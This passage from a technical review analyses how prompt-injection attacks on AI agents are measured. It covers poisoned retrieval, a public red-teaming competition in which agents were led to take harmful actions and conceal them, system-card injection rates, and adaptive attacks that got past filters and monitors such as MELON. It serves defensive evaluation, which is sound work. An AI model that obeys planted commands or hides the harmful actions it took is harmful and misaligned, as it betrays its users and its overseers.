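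*Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) proposes recording, for every attack, whether the retriever returned the document, whether the reranker kept it, and whether the attack worked on the model. In its tests, the attacker edits a product's page to make a shopping assistant recommend the product. The usual protocol records only whether the product's name appears in the answer, without checking whether the edited page reached the model. An edit that makes the page more persuasive can also make it match the shopper's question less well, so the model may be less likely to receive it.

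Chang and colleagues published enough figures to calculate some of these rates. They planted one email in the mailbox of a simulated assistant that ran GPT-4o and had no reranker, then asked the assistant ten ordinary questions, five times each. The last column is the overall success rate divided by the retrieval rate.

| Attacker's goal and method | Retrieved | Succeeded | Succeeded, if retrieved |
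|---|---|---|---|
| Send a phishing link, question repeated | 56% | 38% | 68% |
| Send a phishing link, optimised string | 100% | 66% | 66% |
| Send a phishing link, both | 100% | 84% | 84% |
| Email all contacts, both | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Run harmful code, both | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| Run harmful code in a team of agents, both | 100% | 80% | 80% |

In the first two rows, the overall rates differ by 28 points, but the rates after retrieval are almost equal. The optimised string helped get the email retrieved but made no visible difference to whether GPT-4o followed the email's instructions. With harmful code, the search retrieved every email, but the model blocked nearly all of the attacks. That protection disappeared in a team of agents, perhaps because the agent that runs code receives only a request from another agent and never the email. The researchers also used a different payload for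 the team, so the change may not be due to the agents alone. With only 50 runs per row, differences of 10 or 20 points may be chance.

Retrieval can also be the weaker stage. *RAG Safety* (2025) planted false entries in knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between named things. The systems usually retrieved the false entries, but the models were more resistant when writing their answers. They tended either to reject the false information completely or to let it dominate the answer.

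We can only estimate how much each stage reduced the attack's success in Nie and colleagues' results. PoisonedRAG succeeded 88.20% of the time in the simple pipeline, so GPT-4o must have accepted a planted document at least that often when it received one. If it accepted surviving chunks at the same rate, they reached it in only 13% to 15% of cases in the full pipeline, and nearly all the protection came before generation. But a chunk may lack the false answer that the whole document contained. If so, chunks reached GPT-4o more often and failed during generation.

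Their scores also suggest that an attack can count as successful even when the model's answer contains the correct one. In the simple pipeline, 32.60% of GPT-4o's answers contained the correct answer and 88.20% matched the attacker's. These rates add up to 120.8%, so if both cover the same questions, at least a fifth of the answers counted as both correct and hijacked. Some of these may have mentioned the attacker's claim only to reject it.

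An attack may not have caused all of its recorded successes. In the full pipeline, PoisonedRAG succeeded against Qwen3-Max in 12.33% of cases, but the share of correct answers barely changed, from 58.15% without the attack to 58.07% with it. The model may have given some of the attacker's wrong answers without receiving the planted text. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem in their RAG tests by excluding questions for which the system gave the attacker's answer before they planted anything.

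Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, extend such checks to defences. They compare answers to the same question with and without planted documents, and with and without the defence. Existing defences stop some attacks, they find, but can also introduce the attacker's answer where it did not appear without the defence. If a defence stopped 30 attacks in 100 and introduced 10 new failures, the success rate would fall by 20 points, and the new failures would not be visible in that figure. Dahal and Xiong also separate answers that endorse the attacker's claim from those that merely mention it, and find that the defence that ranks best can change with the criterion used.

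## Published injection rates for tool use, coding, browser and computer-use agents

Companies usually publish injection rates by agent setting, such as coding or browsing, rather than by input channel. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that in pre-release tests, attackers succeeded in 0.07% of attempts when the agent operated a computer, 2.64% when it used a browser and 56.87% when it wrote code. These rates are for agents without Anthropic's special safeguards against injection.

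Seven months earlier, VentureBeat reported that attackers never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in coding, but succeeded on a graphical interface 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Neither set of figures isolates the effect of the setting, because the attackers, tasks and scoring also differed.

### The public competition

The competition organised by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, is the broadest public comparison of settings. It ran for three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. Several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes helped plan it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded.

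Each of the 41 scenarios began partway through a conversation between a user and an agent, with one place where the participant could insert text. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew which harmful action they had to cause. The agent then had one turn to act. Real attackers seldom know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

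In most scenarios the agent also had to hide what it had done. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a planted command tells it to mark a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the agent's final reply.

Requiring attacks to hide the harmful action lowered their success rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the second check in about 53% of those, for an overall rate of 8.5%, the highest of any model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%. Its reply passed the check in 23.7% of the cases where it took the harmful action, so it must have taken the action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini was therefore 17 times as vulnerable as Opus by the competition's measure, but only about eight times when all harmful actions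 count, hidden or not.

Many scenarios were vulnerable even when the success rate per attempt was low. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 and broke it in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios (four others were in a trial round). They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

| Setting | Scenarios | Where the attacker's text went | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 18 | A field in a tool's reply, such as a message or review | 4.82% |
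| Computer use | 8 | A sidebar, advertisement or similar part of a page the agent saw in screenshots | 3.13% |
| Coding | 15 | Code comments, configuration files and descriptions of proposed changes | 2.51% |

Attacks succeeded almost twice as often in tool use as in coding, the largest gap in this table. The input channel can't explain this gap, because in both settings the agent received the command as text it had fetched while working. In computer use, the command arrived as an image. If images had protected these agents as much as they did in the Pictionary experiments, we would expect computer use to have the lowest rate, but it had the second-highest.

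Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding had the lowest rate because they built those scenarios from transcripts of real coding agents, which may resemble the data companies use for safety training. In tool use, a language model often simulated the tools' replies. DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and SecAlign 70B were not tested on computer use because they cannot process images. Open models like these were generally easier to attack, so leaving them out probably lowered the average for that setting.

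Tool use was the weakest setting on average, but Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were weaker in computer use. Opus 4.5 had rates of 1.1% in computer use and 0.6% in tool use, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had rates of 16.2% and 8.9%. Dziemian and colleagues call Opus 4.5 the only exception, although the gap they report for Gemini 2.5 Pro is larger.

### Attacks that carried over

To measure transfer between models, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and replayed them on all 13 models and two others. The attacks succeeded most often against Qwen3-VL-235B (53%) and least often against Opus 4.5 (2.5%).

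Attacks that had broken well-defended models transferred best to other models. The 44 replayed attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had broken Qwen3-VL-235B never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The optimised images of 2024, by contrast, failed on nearly every model they weren't made for.

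Dziemian and colleagues think that an attack strong enough to beat good safety training must exploit a weakness that many models share. That may be right, but participants could also develop an attack on one model and then adapt it to another. Some of the attacks that broke Opus 4.5 may have first been refined against weaker models, which would partly explain why they also work on those models.

Some attacks also worked in many scenarios with only small changes. One template, which presents the agent's work as a simulation, broke nine models across 21 scenarios. No setting has more than 18 scenarios, so the template must have worked in at least two settings. But a single participant wrote all 63 versions and fitted the wording to each case, so this isn't transfer in the strict sense.

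The template worked more widely than most attacks. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies and listed the three most successful in each setting, and only one strategy appeared on more than one list. They expected this, because attackers want different things from a coding agent than from a shopping assistant.

### The benchmark drawn from the competition

Gray Swan now repeats its competitions and turns the best attacks into a benchmark. The version in Anthropic's September card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on many models. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

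| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

Given 15 attempts against Fable 5.1, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. The 2025 models had been weakest, on average, in a setting other than computer use. The Fable 5.1 rates come from five successful runs out of 7,124, so the difference between coding and tool use could easily be chance.

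The gap between companies is too large to be noise, but the test conditions weren't equal. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards made for injection and tested the public versions of other companies' models with any protections they include, which would tend to make Claude look worse. Other conditions may have helped Claude. Anthropic proposed the original competition and advised on its design, and Gray Swan gave the participating companies the attacks made on their own models. A company that trains on such attacks would probably do better against similar attacks later.

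Rates from different editions of the benchmark aren't comparable, even for the same model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Opus 5, citing the card published with the model. By September the rate was 4.8%, but the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic had changed which model answers some of the requests.

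### Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1

Anthropic also reports tests for particular settings. Each result below gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Test | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 40 | 200 | 9.26%, 31 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 scenarios |
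| Coding, stronger attacker | 40 | 200 | 56.87%, 38 scenarios | 12.80%, 36 scenarios |
| Computer use | 14 | 200 | 0.07%, 2 scenarios | 0.07%, 2 scenarios |
| Browser | 110 | 10 | 2.64%, 10 scenarios | 0%, none |

The attacker in the first three rows is Shade, an automated system from Gray Swan that improves its attacks through search and reinforcement learning. For coding, Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, but against earlier Claude models. It then ran the trained attacker unchanged on the new models, so the attacks were adapted to the tasks but not to Fable 5.1. The stronger version had trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

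For the browser test, professional red teamers developed attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them on newer models. Anthropic chose environments in which the agent always encountered the attack, so a low rate can't be due to failed delivery. Some attacks reached the agent as page text and others as screenshots. The published rate combines the two channels, so readers can't tell whether one was riskier.

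Injection rates depended more on the attacker than on the setting. In coding, Fable 5.1's rate was 0.3% with 15 attempts from the public benchmark, 9.26% per attempt against the earlier Shade and 56.87% against the stronger one. Anthropic calls the test with the stronger Shade a stress test, because a real attacker usually can't practise on the victim's exact task and risks detection with every attempt.

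### Which model answered

Most of the successful coding attacks were against an older model, not Fable 5.1. Anthropic runs classifiers that screen for dangerous requests about hacking or biology, and when one is triggered, the older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. With the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of those responses and in none of the 369 from Fable 5.1.

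Against the stronger attacker, the older Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests. Every successful attack was among these, so the success rate was 56.87% over all requests and about 89% over answered ones. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests and never obeyed the attacker.

That is good evidence for Fable 5.1, but weaker than it looks from the count. The model answered only the requests that the classifier let through, and these may have contained the less potent attacks. To find out how Fable 5.1 handles the rest, testers would have to switch off the classifier and run all the attacks on the model. Customers get the whole system, and the relevant figure for them is 56.87% when a product has no injection safeguards.

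The older models also account for most of the successful browser attacks, 21 of 29, although they answered only about 16% of the 1,100 attempts. About 12% of the attempts against them succeeded, compared with about 0.9% of those against Fable 5.1, which answered the rest.

On the public benchmark, by contrast, the switch made no visible difference. Attacks succeeded in 0.06% of runs that an older model answered and 0.07% of those that Fable 5.1 answered.

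### Four models and their order

These are the shares of injection attempts that succeeded against four Claude models in the same tests. The models reasoned before acting and had no injection safeguards.

| Model | Coding, earlier attacker | Coding, stronger attacker | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 2.25% | 0.28% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 0.18% | 2.09% |
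| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 0.07% | 2.64% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 2.50% | 6.04% |

Sonnet 5 was the safest model in coding and browsing but only the third safest in computer use. Of the six possible pairs among the four models, three switch order between the stronger coding test and computer use. The change of setting may not be the cause, because two pairs also switch order between the two coding tests, which differ only in the attacker. Opus 5 went from second safest to least safe between those two tests.

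The computer-use ranking is also uncertain. Attackers succeeded against Sonnet 5 in four of the 14 scenarios, Fable 5.1 in two and Opus 5 in one, so replacing a few scenarios might have changed the ranking.

Reasoning before acting had no consistent effect. Switching it off raised Sonnet 5's rate against the stronger coding attacker from 19.47% to 40.30%, but lowered Opus 5's from 90.93% to 84.94%. Gray Swan also found that some earlier runs labelled as having no reasoning had used it, because a default in Anthropic's software had changed. Anthropic corrected this in the September card, so comparisons with older cards may involve different configurations.

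### Before and after safeguards

Anthropic's main safeguard is a set of probes that check tool results for planted commands before the model acts on them. The browser test used a stronger combination called auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. An attack must therefore get past both the probes and the classifier.

Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes cut the success rate per attempt on Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios the attacker broke fell only from 38 to 36. The probes would therefore help a great deal against someone who gets one try but very little against someone who gets 200. On Opus 5, the rate per attempt fell from 90.93% to 18.21%, but the attacker broke all 40 scenarios with or without the probes.

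The probes helped Sonnet 5 much less, lowering its rate only from 19.47% to 15.76%. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of the four models without probes, but Fable 5.1 had the lowest with them. A buyer who compares models without probes may therefore choose differently from one who compares finished products.

In computer use, the probes did not change Fable 5.1's rate of 0.07%, which was already too low for an improvement to show. In the browser, auto mode stopped every attack on Fable 5.1 across 110 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers try, zero successes would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.7% of scenarios. The red teamers had also developed the attacks against an older model, not against auto mode.

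The word "safeguards" can refer to very different protections, even within one company. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* compared two generations of the company's safeguards, using an attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts per environment. In its chart, the success rate against Opus 4.5 was 8.0% with no safeguards, 7.6% with the old ones and 1.4% with the improved ones. Anthropic added that even 1% "still represents meaningful risk".

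### Reading the older figures

The 0% and 78.6% that VentureBeat contrasted for Opus 4.6 come from different attacks on different sets of tasks. Anthropic reported coding and computer use as separate tests, and in the September card each test has its own scenarios and an attacker optimised for them. VentureBeat's description of moving "that same attack" from coding to a graphical interface makes the comparison look like a matched experiment.

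The percentages also measure different things. For Opus 4.6 in computer use, 17.8% is the success rate of a single attempt. The 78.6% after 200 attempts matches attacks succeeding in 11 of 14 scenarios, and the 57.1% with safeguards matches 8 of 14. The September test had 14 scenarios. If the earlier test did too, attacks succeeded in three fewer scenarios with safeguards, and one scenario more or less would have changed the published rate by about seven points.

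Browser figures can mislead in the same way, because some count scenarios and others count individual attacks. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview, reports a rate for Opus 4.6 of 80.41% without safeguards (119 of 148 scenarios) and 7.43% with them. The 8.0% for Opus 4.5 is a share of individual attacks, so comparing it with 80.41% doesn't show that the newer model was ten times as vulnerable. The two measures can differ widely for the same model. Fable 5.1's browser rate is 2.64% by attempts and 9.1% by scenarios.

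Fable 5's injection rate for coding shows how much a published figure can change without a new model. Digital Applied (2026) quoted 0.41% from Fable 5's June model card, but in September Anthropic reported 9.70% for the same model. Both tests used 200 attempts per scenario. In the September test, 99% of the answers counted came from an older model, Opus 4.8. This can't fully explain the increase, because Opus 4.8's own rate in June was only 2.09%. Something else must also have changed, such as the attacker or the scenarios.

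Anthropic has released several models since Fable 5.1, so a rate from September already describes an older product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after Fable 5.1, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an improvement in the cheaper Haiku 5.5. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1.

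### What a matched comparison would need

The setting determines both which channels an agent has and what an attacker can make it do. In the competition, participants might have to make a tool-using agent mark an email as read or make a coding agent insert a backdoor into a program. This difference in goals alone could change the success rate. When Sakib and colleagues compared tool outputs and descriptions, they found that the attacker's goal mattered more to a model's results than the channel did.

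Refusal rates for harmful user requests are also hard to compare across settings. In Anthropic's September tests, Opus 5 refused 83.6% of malicious coding requests, the lowest rate of four models, and 93.75% of malicious computer-use tasks, the highest. The two tests used different requests, so the setting may not explain the difference. Resistance to injection also does not guarantee refusals. Opus 5.5 resisted injection at least as well as Opus 5 but refused malicious requests less often than any other model in its comparison.

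To isolate the effect of the setting, testers would need to keep the task and the attacker's goal the same. They could use the office assistant's invoice. A tool-using agent could pay it by calling a payment function, a coding agent by running a payment script, a browser agent by reading and filling in the bank's web page, and a computer-use agent by viewing screenshots of the same page and clicking on it. In every version, the supplier would plant a command to send the money to another account, and testers would count the attack as successful only if the money arrived there.

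Measuring the channel's effect would require a separate test. A browser agent can read the supplier's note as page text or in a screenshot, so testers could change the form while keeping the agent, page and available actions the same. They could also do the reverse, giving the note as text to tool-using, coding and browser agents and comparing the results. Some combinations are impossible, since an agent that receives only screenshots can't take the note as text.

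Testers would also have to optimise a separate attack for each version, with equal effort and the same number of attempts, against the model under test instead of its predecessor. They would log whether the command reached the agent and which model answered, and run every version both with and without the same safeguards.

Such a test would have to be much larger than most published tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between attacks that succeed in 5% of scenarios and in 10%, at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need about 435 independent scenarios in each setting, or fewer if they used the same scenarios in every setting. Anthropic's computer-use test has 14. Attackers broke two of them with Fable 5.1, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 43% of scenarios.

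## Defences tested with fixed attacks and again with adapted ones

Researchers often test a defence by replaying a fixed set of attacks that worked on earlier models, so a defence can look strong simply because the attacks weren't designed for it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

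### Twelve defences retested

Three of the defences rely on prompting: Spotlighting (marking untrusted text), prompt sandwiching (repeating the user's request) and RPO (adding an optimised prompt to prevent jailbreaks). Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters that screen text with a separate classifier. Data Sentinel and MELON run a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

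In all the adapted attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes payloads, scores how close each one comes to working, keeps the best and revises them. Nasr and colleagues automated this process using gradients, reinforcement learning and a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

They ran the search on 80 AgentDojo cases, with up to 800 queries per case. In the table, the fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard template, and utility is the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini-2.5 Pro completed.

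| Defence | Gemini-2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini-2.5 Pro, adapted | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adapted | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
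| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A researcher who tested a defence on this model with the fixed attack alone would have measured a 0% attack success rate whether or not the defence had any effect.

On Gemini-2.5 Pro, some defences did little even against the fixed attack. Spotlighting, for example, lowered the attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%. Nasr and colleagues mention fixed-attack success rates as low as 1% for the prompting defences, but the 1% figure comes from combining Spotlighting with Meta SecAlign, where the rate was only 5% to begin with. The adapted attack raised the rate to 99%.

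Some defences did make the adapted attack less successful. PIGuard cut the attack's success rate on Gemini-2.5 Pro from 100% to 71%, although the agent then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Spotlighting, a prompting defence, cut the rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, a drop of about 22 of the 80 cases, although Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness. The drop is probably too large to be sampling noise, but the search's results vary a lot between runs, so a second run might have succeeded in more cases.

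The adapted attacks also succeeded against defences that train the model. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search attack reached 96%. The reinforcement learning attack broke StruQ in every case tested. On a set of harmful requests, it succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and 98% of the time against RPO.

Data Sentinel's developers reported that it missed almost no attacks, but an attacking model trained with reinforcement learning learned to get past it every time. Its attacks scored poorly at first, but partway through training it found a few that partly worked and quickly improved them. Testers who stopped early would have recorded the defence as resistant.

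Knowing how a defence works can also help an attacker. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON treats the call as the result of an injection. Against Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about this check. Given a full description, it found commands that took effect in only one of the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%.

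At least one participant broke each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that people and the search both attacked, while the search broke 69% of them. But this compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best broke 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

The competition's success rates per submission are a poor measure of the defences. With Spotlighting in place, the rate rose for four of six models, and for Gemini-2.5 Flash it went from 28.8% to 43.7%. Participants earned more points for shorter attacks, so many of the successful submissions may be trimmed versions of attacks that already worked.

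Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, such as tool filtering, because injections against them were bound to fail in most cases. The study therefore doesn't show that every kind of defence fails. They note that the defences they left out suit only some tasks.

Research on image classifiers went through a similar cycle. To fool a classifier, an attacker usually computes a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. Some defences added a step that made this gradient useless, so the attack failed even though images that fooled the classifier still existed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences from one conference relied on this effect, and they broke six completely and one partially. If the added step g barely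 changes an image x (g(x) ≈ x), an attacker can apply g as usual but leave it out when computing the classifier f's gradient, using ∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z) at z = g(x). Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke 13 more defences, even though their developers had tried adapted attacks. Adversarial training, which creates new attacks against the model throughout its training, has held up better. But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that it scales poorly and doesn't protect against kinds of attack that the training left out.

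### Government tests

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, released in January 2025 by the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how much a better-tailored attack can raise the success rate against the same model. CAISI tested an agent running Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, where the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and its British counterpart then developed new attacks on some of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and tried them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

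The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's banking, travel and Slack suites, so they were adapted to the model more than to the tasks. An attacker could use them without knowing much about the victim's system.

CAISI also found that repeating attacks raised the average success rate across five attacker goals from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. The goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would have succeeded in almost every case. Some cases must therefore have resisted nearly every repetition, and breaking them might take a different attack.

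In a 2025 government evaluation, CAISI found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were far more susceptible to hijacking than leading American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested another Chinese model with public and adapted attacks. For each combination of model, attacker's goal and document type, testers found which of 31 public attacks worked best on one set of cases, then ran it on another set. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

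The testers then ran an automated search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open models but fewer than the American closed ones. The public attacks could not have shown this gap with the American models, because no model can do better than 0%. The comparison is not quite even, since the American models ran with their companies' safeguards and GLM-5.2 had none added. The search covered only one attacker's goal and one type of document.

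### Three errors in judging defences

Developers can misjudge a defence if they count the failure of a transferred attack as resistance, train or filter against only one family of attacks, or concentrate on the channel with the best-known benchmark.

A transferred attack may fail because it doesn't suit the new target. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warned that existing attacks had been tuned only against existing defences and often fail because testers make a correctable mistake in applying them. For example, the older attacks on document retrieval mostly failed in a full pipeline, but one worked after researchers rebuilt it for that setting. The problem grows as models improve. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* observes that models increasingly resist known fixed attacks.

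Testers can check whether an attack is working. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change an image without limit should always fool the classifier, so anything less than complete success means the attack is faulty. For language models, a similar check is to run the attack without the defence. If the attack fails even then, as the fixed attack did on GPT-5 Mini, the test can't measure what the defence adds.

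Training or filtering against one family of attacks does not stop the others. Many of the payloads that got past the filters in *The Attacker Moves Second* looked like routine office notes. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block many harmless messages.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reports that training on more injections left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a bigger collection of attacks may contain the same one many times over.

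Damianakis and Psounis measured how varied the common test sets are. They sorted injections into six overlapping classes by how the attacker constructs the text, regardless of what it asks for or how it reaches the model. They compared 4,663 templates from 13 benchmarks with a sample of 4,000 from the LLMail-Inject contest, whose participants could revise their attacks against working defences.

| How the attacker constructs the text | All 13 benchmarks | InjecAgent | AgentDojo | LLMail-Inject |
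|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an instruction | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Imitates a trusted format | 35% | 20% | 94% | 76% |
| Disguises the wording | 5% | 0% | 8% | 69% |
| Offers a false reason to comply | 29% | 0% | 89% | 67% |
| Changes the model's role or situation | 14% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Dictates the form of the response | 8% | 1% | 0% | 12% |

Damianakis and Psounis count an attack class as covered if at least 5% of a benchmark's templates use it. By that measure, InjecAgent covers two classes and AgentDojo covers four. A low success rate on either benchmark gives little evidence about attacks from the classes that benchmark doesn't cover.

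Disguised wording shows the largest gap, appearing in 69% of the contest templates but only 5% of the benchmark ones. The gaps for trusted formats and false reasons depend on the benchmark, since AgentDojo uses both more often than the contestants did. Most contest submissions failed, so the contest figures show which techniques attackers tried rather than which ones worked.

Even a well-adapted attack can leave a channel untested. The AgentDojo attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* all arrive in tool outputs, as do the emails, calendar events and documents in the GLM-5.2 evaluation. Neither test would reveal a weakness like Gemini-3-Flash's to commands in tool descriptions. Developers guided by such benchmarks have a reason to keep improving protection for tool outputs, and several published defences treat those outputs as the only untrusted text. This suggests the best-known benchmarks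 influence where developers focus, although nobody seems to have measured how companies divide their effort.

### How often attackers adapt

One objection to adapted tests is that they overstate the risk to ordinary systems. Few attackers will send hundreds of queries to one target, and many systems may mostly encounter copied attacks that take little effort. Nasr and colleagues accept part of this. They assume an attacker with large computing resources, they didn't set out to measure how hard each defence is to break, and they say filters can still block unsophisticated attacks. Their search also received the filters' confidence scores, which an outsider would rarely see.

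Evidence from outside the laboratory gives the objection some support. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found injections at more than 12,000, or about one in 100,000. Someone who posts an injection on a public page often can't know which model will read it, so they can't easily adapt it to a particular defence. However, the count doesn't show how many of the injections worked or how many were copies.

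The researchers also examined 13 publicly disclosed incidents from 2024 to 2026. None combined more than three of the six classes, and only one used disguised wording in its main form, compared with 69% of the contest templates. Real attacks may therefore be simpler than those in contests, although 13 incidents are a small and unrepresentative sample. One incident, the EchoLeak exploit of Microsoft 365 Copilot, used wording chosen to get past the product's injection filter, so adapted attacks are not confined to research.

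Adapting an attack is also taking longer in some cases. According to Computer Weekly, the time red teamers at Britain's AI Security Institute needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The extra time would discourage a casual attacker, but an attacker only has to find such a jailbreak once.

Injections can take much less effort to adapt. When the AgentDojo search succeeded, it typically needed 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. An attacker who can buy access to the same product could make that many attempts without touching the victim's system. Others could then copy the result, as the workspace attacks that also worked in the other three suites suggest, so an attack reused with little effort may already have been adapted by someone else.

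A fixed test is most informative for a system that mainly faces mass-produced attacks, provided the test set is recent and varied. If the office assistant only summarised public web pages, a fixed test might cover much of its risk. But it also pays invoices, so a fraudster has a reason to target it and keep revising the attack.

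## Reporting robustness by channel, by worst case or as one figure

A fraudster who keeps revising an attack on the office assistant can also change the channel it arrives through. Testers who measure several channels get an attack success rate for each and must decide whether to publish them all or combine them. That decision can change which model looks safer, even when the measurements are the same.

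### Four summaries of the same results

Suppose testers run the same N cases once through each of several channels. Let y<sub>c,j</sub> be 1 if the attack through channel c succeeds in case j, and 0 if it fails.

| Summary | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Table by channel | r<sub>c</sub> = (1/N) Σ<sub>j</sub> y<sub>c,j</sub>, listed for every c | The success rate through each channel |
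| Worst-case rate | W = max<sub>c</sub> r<sub>c</sub> | The success rate through the weakest channel |
| Pooled rate | P = (1/N) Σ<sub>j</sub> max<sub>c</sub> y<sub>c,j</sub> | The share of cases in which at least one channel let an attack through |
| Exposure-weighted average | A = Σ<sub>c</sub> w<sub>c</sub>r<sub>c</sub> | The success rate of all attacks together, if a share w<sub>c</sub> of them comes through channel c |

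The weights w<sub>c</sub> add up to 1. An attacker who must use the same channel for every case can reach W, while one who can try every channel on each case can reach P.

The pooled rate always lies between the largest single rate and the sum of the rates:

max<sub>c</sub> r<sub>c</sub> ≤ P ≤ Σ<sub>c</sub> r<sub>c</sub>.

Every case where an attack succeeds through the weakest channel also counts in P, so P can't be lower than W. A case where attacks succeed through three channels counts once in P but three times in the sum of the channels' success rates, so P can't be higher than that sum. P also can't exceed 100%.

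Suppose attacks on the office assistant succeed in 20 of 100 cases through email text and in 20 of the same 100 through scans. The pooled rate, which is the share of cases where an attack succeeds through at least one channel, is 20% if the same 20 cases succeed through both and 40% if no case does. If success through one channel is independent of success through the other, the pooled rate is about 1 − 0.8<sup>2</sup>, or 36%. The table by channel is identical in all three situations, so testers can calculate the pooled rate only if they recorded the results for each case.

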